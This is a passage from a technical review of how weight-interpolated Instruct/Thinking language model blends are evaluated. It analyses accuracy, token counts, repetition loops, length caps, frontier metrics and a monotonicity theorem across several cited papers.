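When some answers loop until they reach the token cap, the mean token count can depend heavily on the cap. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers finish after 12,000 tokens each and the other 10 loop forever. The mean is 14,000 tokens with a cap of 32,000 and 18,800 with a cap of 80,000, while accuracy and the median of 12,000 stay the same. The mean is still the right measure of cost, since an operator pays for the looping tokens too. But it should be reported with the median, which shows how long a typical answer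 is, and the cut-off rate, which shows how far the mean depends on the cap.

Interpolation itself can change how often a model loops. Wang, Kong and colleagues (*QAM*, 2026) interpolated linearly between two different averages of the same 40 checkpoints, saved during the pretraining of a 9-billion-parameter model. Here are their measurements on GSM8K.

| Position on the line | Answers with a loop (%) | Answers with the expected final marker (%) | Median length (characters) |
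|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 | 13.7 | 1,027 |
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 34.3 | 840 |
| 0.75 | 14.8 | 79.1 | 374 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 91.0 | 298 |

Accuracy also rose along this line, from about 12% a quarter of the way along to 45% at the end. These are pretraining checkpoints, so the numbers can't be applied to an Instruct and Thinking pair. But they show that a blend's answers can become shorter and more accurate just because it loops less. A plot of accuracy against tokens can't distinguish this from more efficient reasoning, so the loop rate is worth recording.

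It makes more sense to count repetition loops than to suppress them with a decoding rule that penalizes repetition, because solving a mathematics problem often requires repeating an expression exactly. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* tested one such rule, DRY, and found that it reduced accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school competition problems, a Qwen model using DRY failed 85 problems that it had solved without it, and in 58 of those cases the answer reached the token limit.

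### What to store for every answer

All of the scores are cheap to recalculate later if the evaluator keeps one record per answer.

| Stored item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Question and sample number | Pass@k, Vote@k and averages for each question |
| Full text and extracted answer | Scoring again with a different extraction rule |
| Correct or incorrect | Mean@k |
| Tokens before and after the closing tag | Token count, split into reasoning and answer |
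| Closing tag present or absent | Thinking ratio |
| Finished, or stopped at the cap | Cut-off rate |
| Loop present or absent | Loop rate |

The settings that apply to a whole run (template, temperature, top-p, cap and software version) belong with these records. The software version is included because software can affect scores. Pape and colleagues (2026), whom Verma cites, ran one distilled reasoning model on five inference engines and got GSM8K scores that differed by up to 16.6 points.

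*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of accuracy and token use, released most of these items for every answer but left out the full texts. Other researchers can therefore recompute the published scores, but they can't try another extraction rule or search for loops. *OckBench* also counts a failed request as a wrong answer but leaves it out of the average token count. If failures are common, accuracy and average token count then describe different sets of answers.

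### The same checkpoints in two papers

Two of the main papers on interpolation disagree about the parent models themselves. Both tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on AIME 2025.

| | Taiqiang Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 80.4% with 22,813 tokens | 71.7% with 21,340 tokens |
| Instruct | 46.6% with 15,097 tokens | 49.2% with 8,384 tokens |
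| Blend at λ = 0.5 | 62.5% with 11,189 tokens | 65.8% with 10,533 tokens |
| Samples per question | 64 | 8 |
| Temperature and top-p, Thinking and blends | 0.6 and 0.95 | 0.6 and 0.95 |
| Temperature and top-p, Instruct | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.95 |

The Thinking model's scores in the two papers differ by almost nine points, and the Instruct model's answers are 80% longer in one paper than in the other. Oddly, the results for the midpoint blend are much the same in both.

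Decoding settings can't explain the difference for the Thinking model, because both papers used the same temperature and top-p. They probably don't explain the Instruct model's extra tokens either, because blends close to the Instruct end show the same discrepancy and both papers decoded those identically. For example, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' blend at λ = 0.2 averaged 16,794 tokens, while Yang and colleagues' blend at λ = 0.3 averaged 9,280.

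Chance variation between samples looks too small as well. Yang and colleagues also tested a router that sends each question to one of the two parents. On AIME 2025 it sent every question to the Thinking model, effectively repeating the Thinking run. It scored 73.3% with 21,035 tokens, only 1.6 points from the original run.

Their scores may be based on four samples per question rather than eight, though, which would make them noisier. All 26 AIME 2025 accuracies in their main results are multiples of 1/120, as expected from four answers to each of 30 questions. With eight answers, about half should have been odd multiples of 1/240.

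A difference in the length cap would fit the whole pattern. Neither paper gives a cap in its experimental set-up, but Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' must have been above 32,151 tokens, the average for the blend of the first 12 layers. It was probably well above that, since 42.5% of that blend's answers were correct and can't all have ended just short of the cap. If Yang and colleagues used 32,768 tokens, a common choice for reasoning models, the Thinking model would lose some long solutions that it completes under the higher cap, which would lower its accuracy and slightly shorten its average answer. The Instruct model's loops would stop sooner, which would save many tokens without lowering its accuracy. The midpoint blend's results would hardly change, because its answers are shorter and more of them finish.

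The sizes of these increases are plausible too. If one Instruct answer in seven looped, raising the cap from 32,768 to 81,920 would add about 7,000 tokens to the mean, close to the observed gap of 6,713. If the recovered 8.7% of answers account for all of the Thinking model's 1,473-token increase in the mean, each grew by about 17,000 tokens on average.

This remains a guess. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues used the OpenCompass evaluation framework, and a different framework could differ in its prompt, template, inference engine and extraction rule. A cut-off rate for each model would have tested the guess directly.

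The disagreement changes whether the Instruct model appears to be on the frontier. In Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' results, the λ = 0.5 blend is more accurate than the Instruct model with 26% fewer tokens, so the Instruct model is off the frontier, but in Yang and colleagues' results, the blend needs 26% more tokens and the Instruct model stays on the frontier. Points from different papers therefore shouldn't share a plot, even when the checkpoints are identical.

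### A worked example

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues report AIME'25 results for the larger pair, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in enough detail to draw a frontier by hand. The last column compares each blend with random routing between the two parent models.

| λ | Tokens | Mean@64 (%) | Dominated by | Points above random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,694 | 62.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7,359 | 65.7 | – | off the line |
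| 0.4 | 7,747 | 68.6 | – | 6.5 |
| 0.45 | 8,933 | 69.1 | – | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 11,294 | 73.6 | – | 4.4 |
| 0.55 | 11,309 | 69.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 12,650 | 75.3 | – | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 16,518 | 83.9 | – | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 17,703 | 86.0 | – | 4.0 |
| 0.95 | 18,848 | 85.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 19,227 | 85.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The dominated points can be found by sorting the models by token count and tracking the best accuracy so far. Any model that doesn't improve on that accuracy is dominated. The λ = 0.2 blend uses the fewest tokens, 7,359. The Instruct model comes next and is less accurate, so it is dominated. The 0.55 blend uses 15 more tokens than the 0.5 blend and scores 4.2 points lower, though that dip may be sampling noise. The 0.9 blend dominates both the 0.95 blend and the Thinking model. An operator who trusted these figures would therefore have no reason to use either parent model, Instruct or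 Thinking, for such questions.

Being on the frontier is a weak distinction, however, because a blend only has to avoid being beaten by the other models in the table. The random-routing line is a better test. If a share s of the questions goes to the Thinking model, the expected results are

$$T = (1-s)\,7{,}694 + s\,19{,}227 \qquad A = (1-s)\,62.0 + s\,85.0$$

so the line climbs by about 2.0 percentage points for every extra 1,000 tokens. At 11,294 tokens, s is 31% and the line stands at 69.2%. The blend at λ = 0.5 scores 73.6% with the same number of tokens, so it is 4.4 points above the line. The blend at 0.55 scores 69.4%, which an operator could have matched by flipping a weighted coin.

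The line doesn't reach the λ = 0.2 blend, because no mixture of the parents averages fewer tokens than the Instruct model alone. That blend can only be compared with the Instruct model directly, and it is 3.7 points more accurate with 335 fewer tokens.

An operator can also route questions at random between two blends. Sending 64% of questions to λ = 0.4 and 36% to λ = 0.9 would average the same 11,294 tokens as the λ = 0.5 blend and score 74.8%, 1.2 points higher. In other proportions, the same two blends beat λ = 0.45 by 1.6 points and λ = 0.6 by 1.8, and tie with λ = 0.8. An operator who can keep two models running could therefore cover nearly the whole range above 7,747 tokens with the blends at 0.4 and 0.9. The intermediate blends are useful mainly to someone who can run only one model.

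Random routing is the simplest kind because it ignores the question. Yang and colleagues' router instead uses a model's rating of each question's difficulty. With the 4-billion-parameter pair on MATH-500, it scored 96.4% with 5,435 tokens, about one point higher than random routing would score at that length. The λ = 0.7 blend reached the same accuracy with 4,617 tokens, although a better router could beat a blend. With their 7-billion-parameter pair, whose non-reasoning model is a pretrained model that rates difficulty poorly, the router averaged only 42.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 67.3% for the reasoning model.

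Yang and colleagues describe interpolation as producing a monotonic Pareto frontier, meaning one on which accuracy and tokens rise together. Every frontier has that property, because removing the dominated points leaves only points that gain accuracy as they gain tokens. Their AIME 2024 results contradict the stronger claim that all the blends lie on the frontier in order of λ. For the Qwen3-4B pair, the λ = 0.5 blend scored 73.3% with 9,321 tokens and dominated the λ = 0.3 blend, which scored 67.5% with 9,708. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the λ = 0.3 blend scored 3.3 points higher than the λ = 0.5 blend with less than a quarter of the tokens.

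### What summary scores hide

Comparing two whole curves is awkward, so researchers sometimes reduce each to a single number. Dominated hypervolume is the usual choice. With two objectives it is an area: the part of the plot that lies below and to the right of at least one model, out to a fixed reference point. If the frontier models have token counts T₁ to Tₘ in rising order and accuracies A₁ to Aₘ, the area is

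$$\text{HV} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (A_i - A_{\text{ref}})(T_{i+1} - T_i), \qquad T_{m+1} = T_{\text{ref}}$$

The area depends heavily on the reference point. For the eleven Qwen3-30B-A3B models, with a reference of 60% accuracy and 20,000 tokens, the two parents alone cover an area of about 43,000, and adding the blends raises it to 200,000, almost five times as much. With a reference of 0% and 40,000 tokens, adding the same blends raises the area by only 8%, from 2.48 million to 2.68 million. The area also ignores dominated models, so the poor result at λ = 0.55 does not affect it. Testing more blends can increase the area but never reduce it, which favours whichever method had the larger budget.

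In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) use hypervolume to guide a search for good merges. Their method, MOBO-Merge, fits a statistical model to the merges tested so far and picks the next one based on how much it should increase the hypervolume. They merged instruction-following and mathematics models, and their axes were benchmark scores, not token counts.

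For plain interpolation of two Qwen3-4B models, the search did no better than picking λ at random (0.0659 against 0.0664). An ordinary grid is enough when there is only one coefficient to set. The search helped more with TIES, which had four adjustable settings in their version (0.0847 against 0.0739). They warn that such values are comparable only within one model family and one set of objectives, and that a single number can't show which part of the trade-off a method covers.

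They chose merges on 30% of each benchmark's questions and reported results on the other 70%, a precaution that would improve most interpolation studies. An evaluator who picks the best of eleven values of λ and reports its score on the same questions will usually overstate its performance, because the top score is probably due in part to chance.

OckScore, from Du and colleagues, gives a number to each model instead of each curve. It subtracts a penalty for length from the accuracy in percent:

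$$S = A - 10\,\ln\!\left(\frac{T}{10{,}000} + 1\right)$$

Doubling the length of very long answers lowers the score by up to 6.9 points, and going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens lowers it by 5.1. The logarithm keeps a few models with extremely long answers from dominating the scale.

Du and colleagues tested a blend of the Qwen3-4B pair at λ = 0.6. It reached 20.0% accuracy with 12,092 tokens, compared with 22.0% with 27,238 for the Thinking model and 13.5% with 11,859 for the Instruct model. They report OckScores of 17.06 for the blend, 16.29 for Thinking and 10.10 for Instruct, so the blend ranks above the more accurate Thinking model. All three models are on the frontier, so their ranking depends on how heavily the formula penalizes tokens.

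The reported values don't follow from the formula, however. Du and colleagues specify a natural logarithm, but the two parent models' scores match a base-10 logarithm, which makes the penalty less than half as large. In base 10 the blend should score 16.56, which is 0.27 above the Thinking model. With the natural logarithm it scores 12.1, about 3.2 above the Thinking model's 8.9, and the Instruct model scores 5.7. The accuracy scores come in half-points, which implies 200 questions, so the two-point difference in accuracy is four questions, each answered once.

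The choice of questions also affects the token gap. Du and colleagues selected questions on which models' answers differ most in length, so a blend may save a larger share of tokens on those questions than on an ordinary benchmark.

They describe the coefficient of 10 as an internal calibration and do not claim that it matches the actual cost of tokens. For the Qwen3-30B-A3B results, it selects λ = 0.9, with a score of 75.8. Raising the coefficient has no effect until about 39, when the choice switches directly to λ = 0.4. No coefficient selects the blends at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8. But 0.6 is the most accurate single model within a limit of 13,000 tokens per answer, so an operator with that limit would need the full plot to find it.

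## How accuracy and length change as the mixing coefficient rises

Accuracy and token count don't always move together as λ rises. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues tested the Qwen3-4B Instruct and Thinking pair at seven values of λ on three benchmarks.

| | λ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME'25** | | | | | | | |
| Mean@64 (%) | 46.6 | 52.2 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
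| Pass@64 (%) | 76.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 |
| Vote@64 (%) | 63.3 | – | – | – | – | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Tokens | 15,097 | 16,794 | 12,448 | 11,189 | 12,681 | 17,574 | 22,813 |
| Thinking ratio (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 59.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| **IFEval** | | | | | | | |
| Mean@8 (%) | 83.5 | 79.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| Pass@8 (%) | 89.5 | 87.1 | 84.3 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
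| Tokens | 1,174 | 4,933 | 6,492 | 2,932 | 1,445 | 1,556 | 2,091 |
| Thinking ratio (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 69.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| **GPQA-Diamond** | | | | | | | |
| Mean@8 (%) | 41.3 | 48.9 | 61.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 65.8 |
| Vote@8 (%) | 39.4 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 67.2 |
| Tokens | 570 | 1,107 | 5,634 | 7,548 | 8,769 | 8,427 | 9,114 |
| Thinking ratio (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 66.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

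The blend at λ = 0.8 is at least as accurate as the Thinking model on all three benchmarks, and it uses 23% fewer tokens on AIME'25, 26% fewer on IFEval and 8% fewer on GPQA-Diamond. Its lead in accuracy is at most 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

### The three stages

Taiqiang Wu and colleagues divide the sweep into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, answers get longer but almost never contain the closing tag. Pass@k rises, and Mean@k rises more slowly. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the closing tag goes from appearing in almost no answers to appearing in almost all, and Mean@k climbs steeply. Above 0.6, answers keep getting longer but accuracy improves little, which they take as evidence of overthinking.

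The thinking ratio follows this description closely on every benchmark. Accuracy and token count follow it only in places.

As λ rises from 0 to 0.4, accuracy on AIME'25 gains only 9.2 of the 33.8 points that separate the Instruct and Thinking models. On GPQA-Diamond, it rises from 41.3% to 61.3%, which is 82% of the gap between the two models, although 96% of the answers at λ = 0.4 still lack the Thinking model's closing tag. On IFEval, Mean@8 and Pass@8 both fall. Token counts grow more than fivefold on IFEval and almost tenfold on GPQA-Diamond, but on AIME'25 the count at 0.4 is lower than the Instruct model's.

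Between 0.4 and 0.6, the paper describes token counts as rising gently in one passage and falling significantly in another. The benchmarks differ:

- On IFEval, the count falls by 78%, from 6,492 to 1,445.
- On AIME'25, it hardly changes (12,448 and 12,681), with a dip to 11,189 in between.
- On GPQA-Diamond, it rises by 56%, from 5,634 to 8,769.

Over this range, accuracy rises by about 15 points on IFEval and AIME'25 with little or no increase in tokens per answer. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rises by 4.9 points and answers use 3,135 more tokens on average.

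AIME'25 accuracy rises 9.5 points between λ = 0.6 and 0.8, slightly more than it rises between 0 and 0.4. Someone who chose 0.6 for hard mathematics because the third stage starts there would therefore lose almost 10 points compared with 0.8. Only the last step looks like overthinking, because from 0.8 to 1 answers grow by 5,239 tokens and accuracy doesn't improve. Pass@64 also falls from 93.3% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy is nearly flat from 0.6 onwards, which matches the description, though the GPQA-Diamond token count falls slightly before it rises again.

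### How a gradual change can produce a jump

Lan and colleagues also found that accuracy and token count change slowly at first, then rise quickly, typically between λ = 0.6 and 0.7, and at a higher λ on harder benchmarks. They call this a phase change and compare it with emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as training compute increases.

The change in accuracy may be separate from the change in the thinking ratio. In Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' sweep, every AIME'25 answer already contains the closing tag at λ = 0.6, but accuracy rises another 9.5 points at higher λ. The model may adopt the format first and then reason more reliably within it as λ increases.

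A jump in the output doesn't require a jump inside the network. For a closing tag that appears with probability p, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the log-odds of the tag appearing rise linearly with λ. On AIME'25 they rise from −4.25 at λ = 0.4 to 0.39 at λ = 0.5, an increase of 4.64. Another increase of that size would bring them to 5.03 at λ = 0.6, a probability of 99.4%. The measured value is 100.0%. The same calculation predicts 99.7% for IFEval (measured 99.6%) and 98.9% for GPQA-Diamond (measured 99.7%). This is a weak test, because any steep S-shaped curve would be close to 100% by λ = 0.6. But it shows that a linear rise in log-odds is enough to take the tag from rare to nearly universal as λ increases by 0.2.

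The networks' internal activity also appears to shift steadily as λ rises. Yang and colleagues recorded this activity at the tag that opens the reasoning block, for 50 MATH-500 questions, and found the direction in which it varied most across the blends. Position along that direction correlated with λ at 0.974.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Wenxuan Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly changed the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model. They calculated the average difference in activity between its thinking and non-thinking modes at a middle layer, then added a fraction of that difference while the model answered 90 AIME problems in non-thinking mode.

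| Fraction added | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 2,800 |
| 0.25 | 20.0 | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 28.9 | 6,200 |
| 0.75 | 46.7 | 9,200 |
| 1 | 60.0 | 15,800 |

Accuracy rose by 1.1 points in the first quarter and by 17.8 in the third. These figures are rough because they rest on only one answer per problem, but accuracy rose slowly at first and faster later, much as it does when λ rises.

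### Blends as intermediate checkpoints

To explain several of these findings, Lan and colleagues hypothesize that a blend approximates an intermediate checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through a training run that turns the Instruct model into the Thinking model.

On this view, reasoning ability emerges along the line between the models because it emerges during training, and blends behave like real checkpoints from that training. Some blends beat the Thinking model because that model is "over-trained" for the benchmark. Its accuracy levelled off partway through training, and further training mostly made its answers longer. Mixing in some of the Instruct model returns it to around the point where accuracy levelled off.

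Lan and colleagues concede that the hypothesis has no rigorous mathematical foundation and that Alibaba's training method was different. The distances between the Qwen3-4B checkpoints suggest that Instruct and Thinking may both have been trained from an unreleased model. In that case, neither was trained from the other, and interpolating between them produces weights that never occurred during training.

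The hypothesis is more plausible within a single training run if the weights move in a nearly straight line. Tianle Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time and measured the fit with R², which equals 1 when the weight moves in one direction at a constant speed. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7 during reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours those that an automatic checker accepts. R² values centred on about 0.4 during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

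Interpolating between the start and end of a reinforcement learning run should therefore give models fairly close to its real checkpoints. The fit may be better than R² indicates, because changes in speed along the path lower R² but don't affect interpolation as long as the path is straight. But Thinking models are usually also trained on examples of reasoning, so their full path is probably more curved.

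Wenxuan Zhu and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained the hybrid Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode, took the difference between the trained and original weights, and added a multiple c of that difference to the original. Setting c = 1 gives the trained model, and higher values move further in the same direction. The results below use the difference after 67 training steps.

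| c | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Answers that finished (%) | Answers with the closing tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 | 7,700 | 100 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | 57.2 | 10,500 | 97 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 69.4 | 14,200 | 90 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 19,200 | 82 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 61.1 | 24,700 | 59 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 41.7 | 28,400 | 34 | 40.6 |

Wenxuan Zhu and colleagues report that, up to c = 2, these models closely follow the relation between accuracy and length seen in the run's real checkpoints, with slightly lower accuracy at a given length. This mildly favours the hypothesis. However, the real checkpoints' average answer length reached only about 7,000 tokens, so the comparison for longer answers relies on a straight line extended beyond the data.

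The extrapolated models seem to match the trained checkpoints less closely at lengths the checkpoints actually reached. When the group scaled the update from the first 15 training steps by 2.5, the model scored 31.1% with 6,800 tokens, well below the 67-step model's 42.8% with 7,700. Scaling an early update seems to lengthen answers faster than it improves them. The experiment also extrapolates one training update rather than interpolating between two released models, as blending does.

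The results for the closing tag were similar to those for the blends. In non-thinking mode, the software has already closed the reasoning block, and the original model never generated the tag in 1,260 answers. The scaled models began to generate it anyway, always once per answer and typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in the original model's thinking mode.

*WARP* (2026), a method for working out what data a model was trained on, already uses interpolated models as "pseudo-checkpoints" because developers rarely release real ones. But it relies on the assumption that interpolated models approximate real checkpoints. To test this for reasoning, researchers would need a developer's saved checkpoints, so that they could compare each blend with the real checkpoint of the same average reasoning length. If the rollback explanation is right, some of those checkpoints should also beat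 the finished Thinking model.

### Three meanings of "monotonic"

Yang and colleagues describe a more orderly picture. They report that raising λ from 0 to 0.9 gives a smooth, monotonic and convex frontier, which makes λ a reliable control for the depth of reasoning. "Monotonic" could refer to any of three claims:

- Accuracy rises with λ.
- Token count rises with λ.
- Accuracy rises with token count.

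Ignoring ties, any two of these claims imply the third, so if one fails, at least one other must fail too. For each Qwen3-4B sweep, the table below gives the largest fall between neighbouring models, including the parent models. Neighbours are adjacent in λ for the first two columns of falls and adjacent in token count for the last. Yang and colleagues' results are for λ = 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

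| Sweep | Accuracy, by λ (points) | Tokens, by λ | Accuracy, by tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, AIME'25 | 0.1 | 4,346 | 24.4 |
| Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, IFEval | 9.5 | 3,560 | 17.8 |
| Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | 0.4 | 342 | 0.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, MATH-500 | 0.3 | none | 0.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, AMC 2023 | 0.6 | none | 0.6 |
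| Yang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 387 | 5.8 |
| Yang and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 3.3 | none | 3.3 |

The best-supported claim is that accuracy rises with λ. Outside IFEval, accuracy falls by more than a percentage point only on Yang and colleagues' two AIME benchmarks, between λ = 0.7 and the Thinking model. Their claim covers λ only up to 0.9, so these falls may lie outside its range. Average accuracy across their five benchmarks rises from 78.4% to 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% as λ goes from 0 to 0.7, then drops to 88.2% for the Thinking model.

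Token count changes less steadily. Even in Yang and colleagues' AIME 2024 results, the average dips between λ = 0.3 and 0.5, though only by 4%, which might be chance. Token count falls far more in Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' AIME'25 and IFEval results.

Reasoning length can also jump upwards. *M2A* (Junjian Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a mathematical reasoning model's task vector to a coding agent, a model that works through a task by taking actions and observing the results. With standard merging, reasoning length stayed close to the original agent's as the coefficient rose, then jumped almost to the response limit. Length grew almost linearly with the paper's own method, which removes the parts of the task vector that would disrupt the agent's pattern of acting and observing. The shape of the length curve therefore depends on which weight changes the coefficient scales, as well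 as on how large those changes are.

On AIME'25, accuracy rises almost perfectly with λ but not with token count. The λ = 0.6 blend scores 71.0% with an average of 12,681 tokens, while the Instruct model scores 46.6% with 15,097, so average answer length is not a reliable way to tell which of two blends is more accurate.

Calling the frontier "convex" also claims that it bulges towards the upper left, so that each extra token adds less accuracy than the one before. Yang and colleagues' AIME 2025 results don't fit this pattern at low λ. Going from the Instruct model to λ = 0.3 adds 2.8 points per 1,000 tokens, but going from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 11.3. Random routing between the Instruct model and the λ = 0.5 blend would score 4.4 points higher than the λ = 0.3 blend at the same token count.

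### The monotonicity theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove that accuracy rises with λ under certain conditions. Let p_I(q), p_T(q) and p_λ(q) be the chances that the Instruct model, the Thinking model and the blend answer question q correctly. The first assumption is that the Thinking model is at least as good on every question:

$$p_T(q) \ge p_I(q)$$

The second is that the blend's accuracy stays near a straight line between the parents,

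$$p_\lambda(q) = \lambda\,p_T(q) + (1-\lambda)\,p_I(q) + \delta_\lambda(q)$$

where the deviation δ has a limited size and changes at a limited rate L:

$$|\delta_\lambda(q)-\delta_{\lambda'}(q)| \le L\,|\lambda-\lambda'|$$

Let G be the average of p_T − p_I over all questions. The theorem is that if L is smaller than G, average accuracy never falls as λ rises. This is because the straight-line part rises at rate G and the deviation can lower that rate by at most L, so the total rate is at least G − L, which is positive.

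The argument is valid and doesn't need the first assumption, because it uses only the average gap. However, the condition that L is smaller than G limits how fast accuracy can rise, as well as preventing it from falling. Accuracy can never rise faster than G + L, which is less than 2G. The theorem therefore covers only curves that are always less than twice as steep as the straight line between the parent models, which excludes any curve with a sudden jump.

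The published sweeps contain such jumps. The rates below are in percentage points per unit of λ.

| Sweep | G | Limit (2G) | Steepest measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, AIME'25 | 33.8 | 67.6 | 85 (λ from 0.5 to 0.6) |
| Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, IFEval | 3.1 | 6.2 | 171 (0.5 to 0.6) |
| Taiqiang Wu and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | 24.5 | 49.0 | 62 (0.2 to 0.4) |
| Yang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 46 (0.5 to 0.7) |
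| Yang and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 71 (0.3 to 0.5) |

Yang and colleagues' other three benchmarks also exceed the limit. Noise may explain some of these cases, especially where G is small, but probably not all eight.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so accuracy could still rise with λ when the condition fails. But if accuracy rises all the way to λ = 1, no blend can be more accurate than the Thinking model, which conflicts with one of the main attractions of interpolation, that a blend may outperform both parents.

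Yang and colleagues justify the limit on δ by proving that the network's internal activity changes continuously with λ. The proof shows that the rate of change has an upper bound, but the theorem needs that bound to be small. They get the bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a difference. If that factor were 1.5 for each of 36 layers, the product would be about two million, which would still allow a very abrupt jump in accuracy.

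### Unclosed reasoning and loops

The IFEval results suggest one cause of the bends. Many of IFEval's instructions limit length or format, and the checker can ignore a block of reasoning only if it can find where the block ends. When a blended model writes long reasoning but never closes the block, the checker counts the reasoning as part of the answer, which may then break the limits. Taiqiang Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the drop in IFEval accuracy to prompts that restrict answer length.

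The numbers at λ = 0.5 fit this explanation. About 70% of the answers have the closing tag. If their accuracy matches the average at λ = 0.6 (85.9%), the rest must score only about 29% to produce the overall 68.8%.

The Pass@8 results also support this. Between λ = 0.4 and 0.5, Pass@8 rises from 84.3% to 93.0%, while Mean@8 falls from 70.2% to 68.8%. A model that closes the block on 70% of its attempts at each question will almost certainly close it at least once in eight attempts, so nearly every question gets at least one well-formed answer even though the average attempt is no better.

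Part of the valley in IFEval accuracy may therefore come from the format rather than a loss of ability. Lan and colleagues also saw scores on a creative writing benchmark fall at some values of λ. They attribute the fall mainly to a mixture of response styles, because human evaluators saw no decline in the writing itself. Accuracy has no valley on AIME'25 or GPQA-Diamond, which need only a final answer that a program can often extract without the tag.

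But format can't explain the token counts. The λ = 0.4 blend averages 6,492 tokens on IFEval, three times as many as the Thinking model, though neither format nor difficulty seems to require such long answers. A small share of answers stuck in loops would be enough to raise the average this much. If 15 out of 16 answers averaged 1,500 tokens and the other ran to 80,000, the mean would be about 6,400.

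Loops could also help explain why token counts on AIME 2025 drop from the Instruct model to λ = 0.5 in Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' results but rise in Yang and colleagues'. If loops become rarer as λ rises, a higher length cap would make Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' curve start high and then fall.

At high mixing coefficients, the length cap may account for some apparent overthinking. In Wenxuan Zhu and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell between c = 3 and c = 5, while the share of answers that finished within the 32,768-token cap fell from 82% to 34%.

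### More accurate centres, more scattered answers

Overthinking can also make a model's individual attempts less consistent even as its most common answer improves. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning. They trained many versions of each of three small models, varying only the strength of the penalty for long answers, so the versions differed in average answer length.

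In many cases, accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens, while an unpenalized version scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. The pattern appeared in both programming and mathematics. It was milder for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalized version matched or slightly beat the best penalized ones.

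Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had earlier attributed such declines to a wider spread of answers. In their simplified model, the answers to a question form a bell curve around a fixed centre. A little more spread can help the language model reach the correct answer, but too much moves most attempts away from it. Nohara and colleagues also let the centre move, and measured the effects of the spread and the shift separately.

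For each question they grouped equivalent answers and found the largest group, called the mode. Mode accuracy is the share of questions for which the mode is correct. Mode leakage is the average share of answers outside the mode:

$$\text{Mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\right)$$

where Q is the set of questions and p_q^mode is the share of answers to question q that belong to the mode.

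As answers grew longer, mode accuracy kept rising even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. Mode leakage also rose among the longest-answering models, so more individual attempts missed the mode. In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues examined most closely, leakage was high for both the shortest and the longest answers and lowest near the best ordinary accuracy. Attempts did not converge on one answer when answers were short, and the mode was often wrong. The mode was correct more often when answers were long, but many attempts still differed from it.

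A model's most common answer (the mode) can be correct on more questions even as its mean accuracy falls. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model's mode is correct on 7 questions out of 10 and makes up 90% of the answers to each. On the other 3 questions, 10% of the answers are correct, so mean accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. A longer-reasoning model's mode is correct on 8 questions but makes up only 78% of the answers to each. If 10% of its answers to the other 2 are correct, its mean accuracy is lower, at 0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 10% = 64.4%.

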